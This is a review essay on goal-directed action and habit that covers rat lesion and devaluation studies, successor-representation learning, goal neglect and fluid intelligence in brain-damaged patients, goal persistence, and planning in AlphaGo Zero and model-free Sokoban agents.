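Killcross and Coutureau's three groups of rats learned to press equally well. By the end of training, they averaged 14.9 presses a minute on the practised lever and 8.1 on the other, and neither kind of brain damage affected these rates. *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* similarly reports that rats with damage to either part of the striatum could still learn a more complicated skill, a sequence of actions.

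Choosing the right action doesn't show that an animal cares about the outcome either. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press for each of two signals. Some then acquired an aversion to the reward. While the reward was withheld, these rats still chose the correct lever and pressed it as much as controls did, so the reward's lower value did not influence them. They pressed less than controls only when the reward came back.

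Conversely, a skill can become automatic and remain goal-directed. Delamater's *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity* describes rats that practised a sequence of actions for either 20 or 60 days. When the reward lost its value, both groups were still equally goal-directed on an overall measure. So we can't tell from a fluent performance whether a rat is choosing by outcomes, and the same is true of people. Nelson cites a man who meant to get his car out, but passed his gardening clothes on the way and put on his boots and jacket as if to work in the garden.

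### Adapting to new rewards and to new routes

Devaluation tests whether an animal can adapt when an outcome changes in value. The route to an outcome can also change, and a learner may handle one kind of change but not the other. Reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of learning from reward, includes three types of learner that differ in this way. In this theory, a "state" is a situation a learner can be in.

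- A model-free learner stores a value for each state or action and adjusts it through experience, without recording which state leads to which.
- A model-based learner stores the links between states and the reward in each, and works out values when it has to choose.
- A successor-representation learner stores the reward in each state, and how often it expects to visit each state in future from where it is now.

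For the successor representation, *Reward Bases* derives the values as follows:

V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR.

R lists the reward in each state. T contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The identity matrix, I, counts the present state. M therefore holds the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits counting for less. The learner can store M and multiply it by the latest rewards, without tracing each path again.

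Because M contains no rewards, an animal can learn it before encountering any. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) applies this to latent learning, in which an animal explores a place without reward and later uses what it learned. M also depends on how the animal usually moves, so two rats that explore the same maze differently can form different expectations.

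To see where this learner goes wrong, imagine two paths. State 1 leads to 3 and then to 5, where the reward is 10. State 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, where the reward is 1. For simplicity, let later rewards count fully. From state 1, a practised learner expects one visit to 5 and none to 6, so

V(1) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 10,

and in the same way V(2) = 1. The learner prefers to start from 1.

If the two rewards are then swapped, and the learner discovers this by starting from 3 and 4 without going back to 1 or 2, it updates R, and M is still correct. It calculates V(1) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 10 = 1 and V(2) = 10, and correctly switches its preference to 2.

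Suppose instead that the rewards stay where they were but the links swap, so that 3 now leads to 6 and 4 leads to 5. The learner again starts only from 3 and 4. After each move, it updates only the row of M for the state it just left, so it corrects the rows for 3 and 4, but its row for 1 still predicts a visit to 5. It now correctly values state 3 at 1 but still calculates V(1) = 10, even though state 1 leads only to state 3.

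| Learner | V(1) and V(2) after the rewards swap | V(1) and V(2) after the links swap |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 |
| Model-based | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |
| Correct values | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 |

A devaluation test would not distinguish the last two types of learner, because it only changes the value of the reward.

In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people in this way, using a procedure described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*. Participants first learned two sequences of three stimuli, each sequence followed by a different reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards or the final stimuli swapped, and chose between the two starting points. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that people had difficulty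 when the final stimuli were swapped, which Momennejad and colleagues called a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". A pure successor-representation learner would have failed completely, but people did not, so they may combine this method with model-based learning.

People may also learn new rewards faster than new links. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) simulates a model-based learner that corrects 90% of its error about rewards with each experience, but only 30% of its error about links. With the numbers above, one experience of each new reward changes V(1) to 1.9 and V(2) to 9.1, so the learner switches. After one experience of each new link, V(1) is 7.3 and V(2) is 3.7, so it still prefers the wrong start. After two, the values are 5.41 and 5.59, and it switches. A single choice soon after the change therefore can't show whether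 a learner has an outdated M or is slow to learn new links. Giving people more experience of the new links would help, as long as they still didn't return to the starting points.

### The trouble with producing habits in people

Evidence is mixed on whether overtraining turns actions into habits in people, as research on rats suggests it should. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues first reported this effect in people in a laboratory experiment with food rewards. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining. Two other groups, led by Rani Gera and Eva Pool, also found that people with more training acted no more habitually than people with less.

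Gera and Pool proposed that most participants had already formed a habit after the shorter training, which left no room for a further increase. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) suggests instead that the supposed habits came from poor devaluation. Researchers can't force participants to eat until they no longer want a snack, and some people are embarrassed to overeat or unsure what the task is for. Someone who still wants the snack has a good reason to keep pressing. The paper's experiment used money instead of food and again found no effect of extra training. If devaluation also worked poorly in the earlier experiments that found no effect, equal pressing in the two groups can't show whether either had formed a habit.

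*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) avoids the problem by testing belief instead of desire. In three experiments, people trained for three days on a task in which pressing a key made a reward more likely. When pressing began to make the reward less likely, they slowed down as much as people with less training. This is stronger evidence that their actions were still goal-directed, at least on simple tasks after a few days of practice.

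Habits do appear when people have little time to respond. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) had people switch between two sets of learned responses, one of which they had practised more. Between about half a second and a second after seeing a stimulus, heavily trained people were more likely than moderately trained people to be drawn to the more practised responses. By two and a half to three seconds, the difference had largely disappeared. People may form habits but usually override them if they have time. That can't be the whole explanation for the difference from rats, because a rat in a fifteen-minute test also has plenty of time.

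### Whether there are two systems

Many psychologists treat goal-directed control and habit as two systems, and often identify them with model-based and model-free learning. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* (2019) argues that researchers use these terms inconsistently and have no coherent theory of how the systems work together. For example, some researchers describe the model-free system as a store of links between stimuli and responses, which contain no values, while in reinforcement learning it stores how good each action is. Either could make a rat insensitive to devaluation, so failing a devaluation test does not show which one the rat has.

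*GOALIATH* (2021) goes further and questions whether a theory of goal-directed behaviour needs the belief and desire criteria, because they may assume more about what happens in the mind than necessary. Heyes and Dickinson's reply to their earlier critics also applies here. Without criteria that an animal can fail, people could explain almost any behaviour by beliefs and desires, even a sunflower turning towards the sun.

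The successor representation also makes a strict division less plausible. According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, a brain could use the same learning rule for both kinds of behaviour. The rule produces model-free behaviour when applied to a record of the present state alone, and much of the flexibility of model-based learning when applied to the successor representation's predictions of future states. This could explain how closely related brain circuits support both. The lesion results are compatible with that idea, because damage to one area could affect the information that a shared learning process receives without destroying a separate system.

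## Brain-damaged patients: planning, keeping to a goal and general intelligence

Some people with brain damage know what they are supposed to achieve, want to achieve it and can carry out every step, but still don't get it done. Some neuropsychologists think these patients have lost a separate ability to keep to a goal, so they may reason as well as ever. Others think the injury has lowered their general intelligence, and that losing track of goals is one of the effects.

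### Three patients who struggled with errands

*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) described three adults with head injuries that affected the prefrontal cortex. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on tests of frontal lobe function. Shallice and Burgess then gave them two tests closer to everyday life.

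In the six-element test, patients had 15 minutes to divide between six simple tasks. They could switch whenever they liked, but there were rules about the order of the tasks and the time to spend on each. In the multiple-errands test, patients went to a London shopping street to buy things such as a brown loaf and a packet of fruit pastilles, and to find out what they needed to know to send a postcard. They also had to follow rules, such as spending as little money as possible.

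All three patients had severe difficulties with both tests and typically spent too long on individual tasks. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They argued that the patients formed intentions but could not reactivate them after a delay unless something in the situation prompted them. Seeing a postbox may remind someone to post a letter, but a patient working on the first of six tasks sees nothing to prompt a switch to the second.

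*Strategy application disorder* (Burgess, 2000) describes people who are disorganised and absent-minded in everyday life, and have trouble planning and making decisions, despite normal scores on traditional tests. According to *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory*, these difficulties appear when there are several possible ways to behave, when people have to decide for themselves what to do and when, and when they have to alternate between tasks. People face all these demands when cooking a meal, but few of them in an intelligence test, because the examiner provides the problems and tells them when to start.

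### Memory, planning and following through

A person can fail at a list of errands by forgetting that the bank closes at noon, by remembering but planning a route that reaches the bank last, or by making a good plan and then spending an hour in the first shop. Burgess, Veitch and colleagues (2000), in *The cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates of multitasking*, tried to distinguish such failures in 60 people with damage to a limited area of the brain and 60 controls of similar age and IQ. They measured how well people learned and remembered the instructions separately from how well people planned, and they modelled memory, planning and keeping to intentions as separate contributors to success.

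Healthy people show a similar division. In *Multitasking*, volunteers ran errands in a computer simulation of a shopping mall and offices. Planning during the task, memory for past information, and the ability to keep locations in mind each helped predict performance, even after the researchers controlled for the other measures.

Some evidence also suggests that people can plan badly but still follow through. *Complex Prospective Memory in Adults with Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* reports that adults with ADHD had considerable trouble planning a set of tasks, but could still recall their plans, start the tasks without a reminder and carry them out. Scores for these components were not significantly correlated in the ADHD group. Taken with the results from Shallice and Burgess's patients, who had intentions but didn't act on them, these findings resemble a double dissociation.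 But the two groups took different tests, and ADHD isn't a brain injury that removed an ability people once had. Poor plans may also be easier to follow if they are simpler.

### Goal neglect

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that this happens because a general factor, *g*, contributes to success in every mental activity. The best single measures of *g* are tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems. In a typical question, the person sees a grid of patterns with one missing and works out which pattern completes it.

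Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, proposed that general intelligence (*g*) largely reflects the same frontal functions that keep people to their goals. They studied goal neglect, in which people disregard a requirement they understand and remember. In their letter-monitoring task, pairs of characters appeared side by side on a screen, and people read out the letters on one side. Later in each trial, a plus sign meant they should watch the right side from then on, and a minus sign the left. Some people carried on as if the sign had not appeared, although they could explain what it meant.

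Duncan and colleagues found that goal neglect was most likely when the task was new, when people got little feedback about their mistakes and when they had to meet several requirements at once. Under these conditions, neglect was closely linked to low *g* in healthy people and was extremely common after frontal damage. They proposed that keeping to a goal and solving new problems depend on the same process, which activates the requirements of a task so that they control behaviour.

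This view also casts doubt on how much of their intelligence Shallice and Burgess's patients had kept. Their intelligence scores came from the Wechsler scales, which include tests of vocabulary and other knowledge that people usually keep after frontal damage. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) cites a study by Duncan, Burgess and Hazel Emslie in which three frontal patients scored much lower on the Culture Fair test, a set of puzzles with geometrical figures, than on the Wechsler scales. Five patients with damage elsewhere showed no such gap. A patient can therefore score high on the Wechsler scales after a frontal injury despite having lost much of their fluid intelligence.

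The same doubt applies to *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test* (2003). The simplified test distinguished patients from healthy people even after the researchers controlled for current IQ, but they too measured IQ with the Wechsler scales.

A later experiment measured how often people neglect rules they know. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, gave 88 adults two tasks with five rules each. The rules told them which key to press for different displays of animals or coloured shapes. Before starting, everyone had to answer questions about the rules until they got them all right. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if the person responded correctly on fewer than a quarter of the trials that required it. This happened in 28% of cases, and in 65% of those the person could still state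 the rule correctly at the end.

The correlation between following the rules and fluid intelligence was 0.57, higher than the 0.38 for remembering a list of digits. It was still 0.57 when the researchers left out rules that people could not state afterwards, so forgetting doesn't explain it. Random errors in both tests make the correlation look weaker than it really is. The reliabilities were 0.79 for rule-following and 0.87 for the Culture Fair test, where 1 would mean no random error, and the corrected correlation is

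0.57 / √(0.79 × 0.87) = 0.69.

Squaring this correlation gives 0.48, so fluid intelligence and rule-following share about half of their variation between people. The link is strong, but someone can still be good at one and poor at the other.

Goal neglect also differs from the failure that Shallice and Burgess described. In the rule tasks, people ignore animals or shapes on the screen that should trigger a response, whereas in the six-element test they have to remember to switch tasks without a prompt. Duncan's group had earlier found that the total number of rules in the instructions affected neglect, even when people knew they could ignore some of them for the time being. Neglect therefore seems to come from difficulty in turning complicated instructions into a usable plan. A patient might be able to make such a plan and still stay too long on the first errand.

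### Two models of general intelligence

Whether keeping to a goal can separate from general intelligence (*g*) depends partly on what *g* is. Spearman proposed that one shared process contributes to every task. Godfrey Thomson argued instead that an intelligence test reflects the average or combined activity of many separate processes. Both models explain why scores on different tests are positively correlated, but they can make different predictions about brain damage.

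To illustrate the difference, suppose a test score is the average of a person's scores on two processes, X and Y, and healthy people average 100 on each. If an injury lowers one patient's X to 80 and leaves Y at 100, the patient's test score is 90.

| | X | Y | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient before the injury | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Patient after the injury | 80 | 100 | 90 |
| Typical healthy person with the same test score | 90 | 90 | 90 |

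Compared with healthy people who have the same test score, the patient is worse at X but better at Y. If Thomson is right, patients with different injuries should therefore show many such contrasts. If one shared process is responsible for both the loss of intelligence and the trouble with a task, patients should do as well on that task as healthy people with the same intelligence score. If a task also needs some ability unrelated to *g*, patients who have lost that ability should do worse than healthy people with the same score, without being better at anything else.

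The advantage on Y shrinks as the number of processes grows. With ten processes, the same injury lowers the average only to 98, and the patient scores only 2 points higher than comparable healthy people on each of the other nine. Few patient studies could detect such a small advantage.

### Card sorting and the Hotel task

*Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) made these comparisons with tests of "executive functions", the processes that organise and control thinking. The first experiment tested 44 patients with frontal damage. One task was a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and must discover the current rule by trial and error. After six correct cards in a row, the examiner tells them the rule has changed.

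The second experiment involved 21 of the patients and included the Hotel task, a more realistic version of the six-element test. People had 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as compiling bills and proofreading. There was not enough time to finish any of them, and the aim was to sample them all. The score was the total number of seconds by which a person departed from the ideal of three minutes per job. Someone who spent all 15 minutes on one job would score 1,440. Someone who divided the time equally between three jobs would score 720, and between four, 360.

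| Task | Patients | Healthy people | *p* before adjusting for fluid intelligence | *p* after adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Listing words by first letter (words in three minutes) | 34 | 42 | below 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Hotel task (seconds from ideal) | 585 | 319 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Explaining proverbs (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
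| Spotting tactless remarks (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

The *p* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were really no difference. After the adjustment, chance could easily explain the difference in card sorting, but not the difference in the Hotel task.

The average scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the patients' impairment fluid intelligence explains. In the first experiment, the patients averaged 91 on the Culture Fair IQ test and the healthy group averaged 104. The correlation of −0.61 between IQ and card-sorting errors implies about one extra error for every three IQ points lost, so the 13-point gap accounts for about 4.3 of the patients' 4.9 extra errors. The correlation for the Hotel task was weaker, at 0.25. If the IQ gap was similar in the second experiment, it would account for only about 50 of the patients'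 266 extra seconds.

Random error in the IQ test makes this kind of adjustment too small. But at a reliability of 0.87, correcting for that error would raise the part of the deficit explained by IQ from about 50 seconds to 57, which leaves most of the deficit unexplained. Random error in the Hotel scores would weaken their correlation with IQ, but it would not by itself make patients score worse than healthy people.

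Thomson's model predicts that patients will do better than comparable healthy people on some tests. Roca and colleagues found little sign of this, but they did not rule the model out, because existing tests may not measure each part of fluid intelligence separately.

Later research supports the contrast between the two kinds of task, with some qualifications. Roca, Manes and colleagues (2013), in *Intelligence and executive functions in frontotemporal dementia*, studied 35 people with a form of dementia that gradually damages the frontal lobes. The 16 patients who were still functioning well did significantly worse than healthy people on the Hotel task, but not on card sorting. Adjusting for *g* removed all the group differences in card sorting. On the Hotel task, the more severely affected patients still differed from healthy people after the adjustment, but the better-functioning patients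 no longer differed significantly.

*The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis* describes something closer to the reverse case. The 36 patients had lower fluid intelligence than the 42 healthy controls, and this accounted for their difficulties with card sorting. But they did not differ significantly from the controls on a multitasking test. If managing several tasks were just another use of fluid intelligence, the patients should have had some difficulty with that test too. However, the group may have been too small to reveal a slight deficit.

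Researchers disagree more about word-listing tests. In Roca's data, the patients' deficit narrowly missed significance after adjustment for fluid intelligence. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, frontal patients still listed significantly fewer words after a similar adjustment. Patients with left frontal damage also did worse than those with right frontal damage, even after the adjustment. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* likewise concludes that fluid intelligence can't entirely explain performance on such tests. The boundary between general and specific deficits therefore depends on the patients as well as the tasks.

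### Whether managing goals is a single ability

A deficit that fluid intelligence doesn't explain could come from the loss of a single ability to manage goals. Roca and colleagues found some evidence for this. For the five tasks where deficits remained, they calculated how much worse each person did than their fluid intelligence predicted. These differences were mostly positively correlated across tasks, but the median correlation among the patients was only 0.14. The remaining deficits were also worse in patients with more damage to the front of the right frontal lobe. Roca and colleagues suggested that the tasks might all require people to change context or perspective. In the Hotel task, for example, people have to stop thinking about the bills and consider how much time is left for everything else.

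Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, tested the idea with 32 patients and 30 healthy people. The patients had damage in various parts of the brain, and Duncan and Roca were among the researchers. There were three tasks:

- A shorter Hotel task had three jobs and lasted nine minutes. Patients were 335 seconds from the ideal on average, compared with 158 for healthy people.
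- In a story task, people read about everyday situations and chose the best answer to questions about them. Patients took 10.5 seconds per correct answer, compared with 7, and made more mistakes.
- In a switching task, people judged either a picture or a word, and a small change in a symbol told them when to switch. Patients took about two-thirds of a second longer to switch after twelve trials of the same kind than after four. For healthy people, the number of trials made no difference on average.

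Smith and colleagues designed the switching task to test whether people become so absorbed in one activity that they lose sight of the larger goal. Such absorption would fit an earlier finding by Tom Manly and colleagues that patients did better on the Hotel task when an occasional sound drew their attention back to the overall goal.

All these deficits remained after adjustment for fluid intelligence. But patients who did badly on one task did not reliably do badly on the others, and only one of the ten correlations between the five measures was significant. The correlation between the Hotel score and the slowdown in switching was −0.01, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the same kind of absorption causes both. The six patients with the worst remaining deficits had damage scattered across the brain, including areas outside the frontal lobes.

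Smith and colleagues concluded that complicated tasks are sensitive to brain damage because they combine many mental processes, and there may be no single process that all of them need. Suppose a task needs ten processes and an injury has a 10% chance of damaging each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is damaged is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, compared with 10% for a task that needs only one process. Many patients would fail each complicated task, but for different reasons. If two such tasks shared no processes, failing one would not make a patient more likely to fail the other.

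This weakens the case for a separate faculty of goal management. It also doesn't support the view that general intelligence explains everything, because fluid intelligence did not explain the deficits. A person can still be low in the trait of keeping to a goal, just as a car can be unreliable without having a reliability part. However, a score on one test, such as the Hotel task, may be a poor guide to how well someone keeps to goals elsewhere.

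The low correlations are evidence against a very strong common ability, but not against a moderate one. If two tests each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 between the underlying abilities would appear as 0.3. With 32 patients, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.59, so it would not be significant. Researchers would need about 85 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. In Smith's data, the Hotel score and response time in the story task had a correlation of about this size, 0.31.

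Reliability is also hard to measure for tests that depend on novelty, because someone who has learned what the test requires no longer faces the same problem. Smith and colleagues gave people two versions of the Hotel task in one session, and the healthy people in particular used a better strategy the second time.

### Where fluid intelligence is located

Duncan and his colleagues argue that fluid intelligence depends on the "multiple-demand network", a set of frontal and parietal areas that become active during many kinds of difficult task. In a study of 80 patients, Alexandra Woolgar and her colleagues found that those with more damage to this network had lower fluid intelligence. Smith and colleagues found the same in their patients, with a correlation of −0.53. Nine of these patients had also taken part in Woolgar's study, and without them the correlation was −0.39. Damage to the network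 did not predict performance on any of the three complicated tasks.

Cipolotti and colleagues disagree about the role of the multiple-demand network. They gave Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of fluid intelligence, to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. Healthy people solved an average of 8.7 of the 12 problems. Patients with right frontal damage solved 6.5, those with left frontal damage 7.7, and those with damage outside the frontal lobes 8.1, which was not significantly below the healthy average. Patients with damage to the multiple-demand network did no worse than patients whose damage lay outside it, and the extent of damage to the network did not predict their scores. Cipolotti and colleagues concluded that fluid intelligence depends mainly on a set of right frontal areas.

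The disagreement may come partly from how the researchers measured damage. Smith and colleagues used the volume of damaged tissue within the network, while Cipolotti and colleagues used the percentage of the patient's total damage that fell within it. On the percentage measure, a 4-millilitre injury entirely inside the network scores 100%, while a 40-millilitre injury half inside it scores 50%, although the larger injury destroys five times as much of the network. The groups of patients with and without damage to the network were also uneven in size, with 153 patients in one group and 23 in the other.

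The two sides partly agree. When Cipolotti and colleagues examined parts of the network separately, damage to one part in the right frontal lobe did predict lower scores. They disagree mainly about the parietal lobes. Among patients with parietal damage, Woolgar's group reported a correlation of −0.65 between damage to the network and fluid intelligence, but it had fewer than ten such patients. Cipolotti and colleagues had 20 and found a correlation close to zero.

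Cipolotti and colleagues found that patients with right frontal damage did especially badly on three problems in which people can look for a pattern that changes step by step. Their scores were much closer to those of patients with left frontal damage on problems that involve adding or subtracting parts of a figure. If further research confirms this, a standard test of fluid intelligence would combine abilities that brain damage can separate, as Thomson's model of *g* suggests. The researchers did not draw firm conclusions because the test had only 12 problems.

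### Patients who persist less and do better

Keeping to a goal too firmly can be as harmful as losing track of it. Holton, Grohn and colleagues studied this in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024), using a game in which people fill a net with seafood. On each turn, the player can take crab, fish or octopus, and the amount of each on offer changes during the game. A net can hold only one kind, so switching means throwing away everything in it. The player earns money only for full nets.

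Suppose a net holds 40 units and a player has collected 12 units of crab. If the offer of crab falls to 2 units a turn while fish is available at 10, finishing with crab will take another 14 turns, but starting again with fish will take only 4. The player should switch if the offers are likely to stay roughly the same. Holton and colleagues compared people's choices with those of a computer model that simulated how the offers might change and chose whichever kind should fill the net soonest.

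The 30 healthy volunteers persisted for longer than was best according to the model, and this tendency grew as the net filled up. They also became less responsive to changes in the offers, especially to improvements in the alternatives. For example, someone collecting crab would still notice a shortage of crab but might ignore an abundance of fish. In a separate memory task, the more people had persisted, the better they tended to remember the position of the item they were collecting relative to the positions of the others.

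Holton and colleagues then gave the game to 23 people with brain damage. Five had damage in a part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low in the middle of the frontal lobes. These five were less inclined than the other patients to persist too long, and needed 0.76 fewer turns on average to fill a net. They did slightly better than healthy people of the same age, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Their choices were no more random than those of the other groups, so they seem to have switched at sensible moments.

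With so few patients, one or two unusual people could have a large effect on the result, so the study can't show how large the benefit would be in other people with such damage. The researchers also chose the five by searching for brain areas where damage was associated with less persistence, then compared their speed with that of the other patients. Choosing them this way could exaggerate the benefit. Brain scans of the healthy volunteers provide some independent support. Between choices, activity in the same area tracked the volunteers' progress towards filling the net, and four of the five patients had damage where this activity was strongest.

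It is also uncertain how well the persistence score reflects a person's usual behaviour. When the healthy volunteers played a second time, the agreement between their two scores was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the confidence interval ran from 0.25, which would be poor agreement, to 1.

*Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* groups this part of the human brain with several areas in other species, including the rat's infralimbic cortex. Heavily trained rats with damage there stayed sensitive to the value of food. In both species, the damage seems to make behaviour less fixed. But a person who keeps collecting crab is still trying to fill a net, while a rat acting from habit may have no goal in mind.

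Whether someone keeps to a goal depends on which goal we mean. Shallice and Burgess's patients spent too long on one task and so failed at the larger goal of doing all six. A player who insists on crab sticks to one way of filling a net and so fills fewer nets than they could. A single score for persistence would therefore be misleading, because the same behaviour can count as too much persistence with a smaller goal or too little with a larger one.

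Persistence is often more useful outside the laboratory. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly (2025), in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, argue that it saves the effort of repeatedly reconsidering a decision, protects people from passing temptations and motivates them when the reward is distant. Persistent people can still change their plans while keeping the same goal. For example, someone who has decided to make lasagne may drive to a second shop for the pasta without considering another meal.

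The review also describes a study in which people chose between goals before or after learning what each would cost. Those who chose first tended to keep their choice once they knew the costs, although they had not yet spent anything on it. Wanting to recover an earlier investment therefore can't fully explain persistence.

Holding on too long and giving up too soon may occur in the same person. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly cite a study in which more apathetic people were slower to abandon a sequence of actions when they should have stopped. Young adults who are more apathetic also tend to be more impulsive. Holton and colleagues suggest that such people may have trouble judging when to continue and when to stop, rather than a general tendency towards one or the other.

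## Game-playing programs: planning within a narrow world

Shallice and Burgess's patients did badly when they had to decide for themselves what to do next. A program that plays Go never has this difficulty, because it has one goal per game and the rules determine when it must act. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. The best programs plan better within the game than any person.

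AlphaGo, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled, learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

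### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes in the current position and the seven before it. It outputs a probability for each possible move, which is a guess about which moves are worth considering. It also outputs an estimate of who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

The search explores what might happen after each move. During training it ran 1,600 simulations for every move, each with three steps.

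1. The program starts from the current position and follows the most promising moves for both sides until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The network estimates who will win from there and suggests moves to try next.
3. The program passes this estimate back to every move on the path, and updates each move's average.

"Most promising" means the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average estimate from all simulations that went through the move. U is a bonus for moves that the network likes or that the search has rarely tried:

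U = *c* × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* is a constant.

Suppose there are only two moves and *c* is 1. The network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, and after 100 simulations the search has tried A 79 times and B 21 times. The bonuses are 0.8 × 10 / 80 = 0.10 for A and 0.2 × 10 / 22 = 0.09 for B. If the search has found a strong continuation for B, so that Q is 0.30 for B and 0.05 for A, the next simulation will try B. If B keeps looking better, it will eventually have more visits than A. In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits, so it can choose a different move from the one the network rated highest.

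The search also trains the network. After each round of games, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the search's visit counts and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then guides stronger searches.

AlphaGo Zero chooses moves mainly by their expected results, which makes it a consequentialist in Ngo's sense, but it stores much of its knowledge about results in its network. If the organisers of a match announced that a win would count only with a margin of at least 20 points, a person would start playing for a bigger lead at once. Engineers could add the new rule to AlphaGo Zero's search, but it would affect only simulations that reached the end of the game. In the others, the network would still value a narrow win as highly as a large one until it had more training. The program therefore combines model-based planning with the reliance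 on stored values found in model-free learners.

### What the search adds

To measure the contribution of the search, Silver and colleagues entered the network in a tournament as a separate player without search. It always chose the move with the highest probability, and its Elo rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the full program with five seconds of search per move. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four. A gap of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win roughly one game in 200,000, although nobody could check this directly.

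The network was still a strong player without search. An earlier AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion was rated 3,144 with search, so the newer network, playing without search, should win about three in eight games against it.

These ratings measure only what search adds during play. Its total contribution is larger, because the network learned by imitating the results of searches over 29 million games and keeps some of that benefit when the search is off. This training might also have taught the network to look ahead internally, so we can't assume that the rating of 3,055 represents play without planning.

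To search, a program needs some way to work out what each move leads to. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go for this. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, which extended the approach to other games but still needed their rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MuZero learned its own model of what follows from each action and used it to search. The model is abstract and does not have to predict what the board or screen will look like.

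### Planning without a planning module

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo predicted that an AGI trained by a model-free method would end up planning anyway, using an implicit model. The puzzle game Sokoban provides a small-scale test of this prediction. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

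In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues used model-free reinforcement learning to train a network to play Sokoban. It had no search and no built-in model of the game, but it performed about as well as programs that had both, and it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. This looked like planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might have produced the same results.

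Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of such a network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They counted a system as a planner only if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and they influence its actions.

To look for plans, they trained probes to predict from the network's internal activity whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. These probes did much better than similar probes given only the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate during the wait.

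The researchers tested whether the plans influenced the agent's behavior, using puzzles with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers changed its internal activity to represent a plan to take the long one. As a control, they made changes of similar size using untrained probes.

| Route changed | Success with trained probes | Success with untrained probes |
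|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was weaker, because it consisted of examples in which the agent seemed to start on a blocked route and then replace it.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that could explain those examples. In a similar network, groups of units called path channels store the direction in which a box or the agent will move from each square. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route hits a wall, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. When two complete routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

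When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels does not fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

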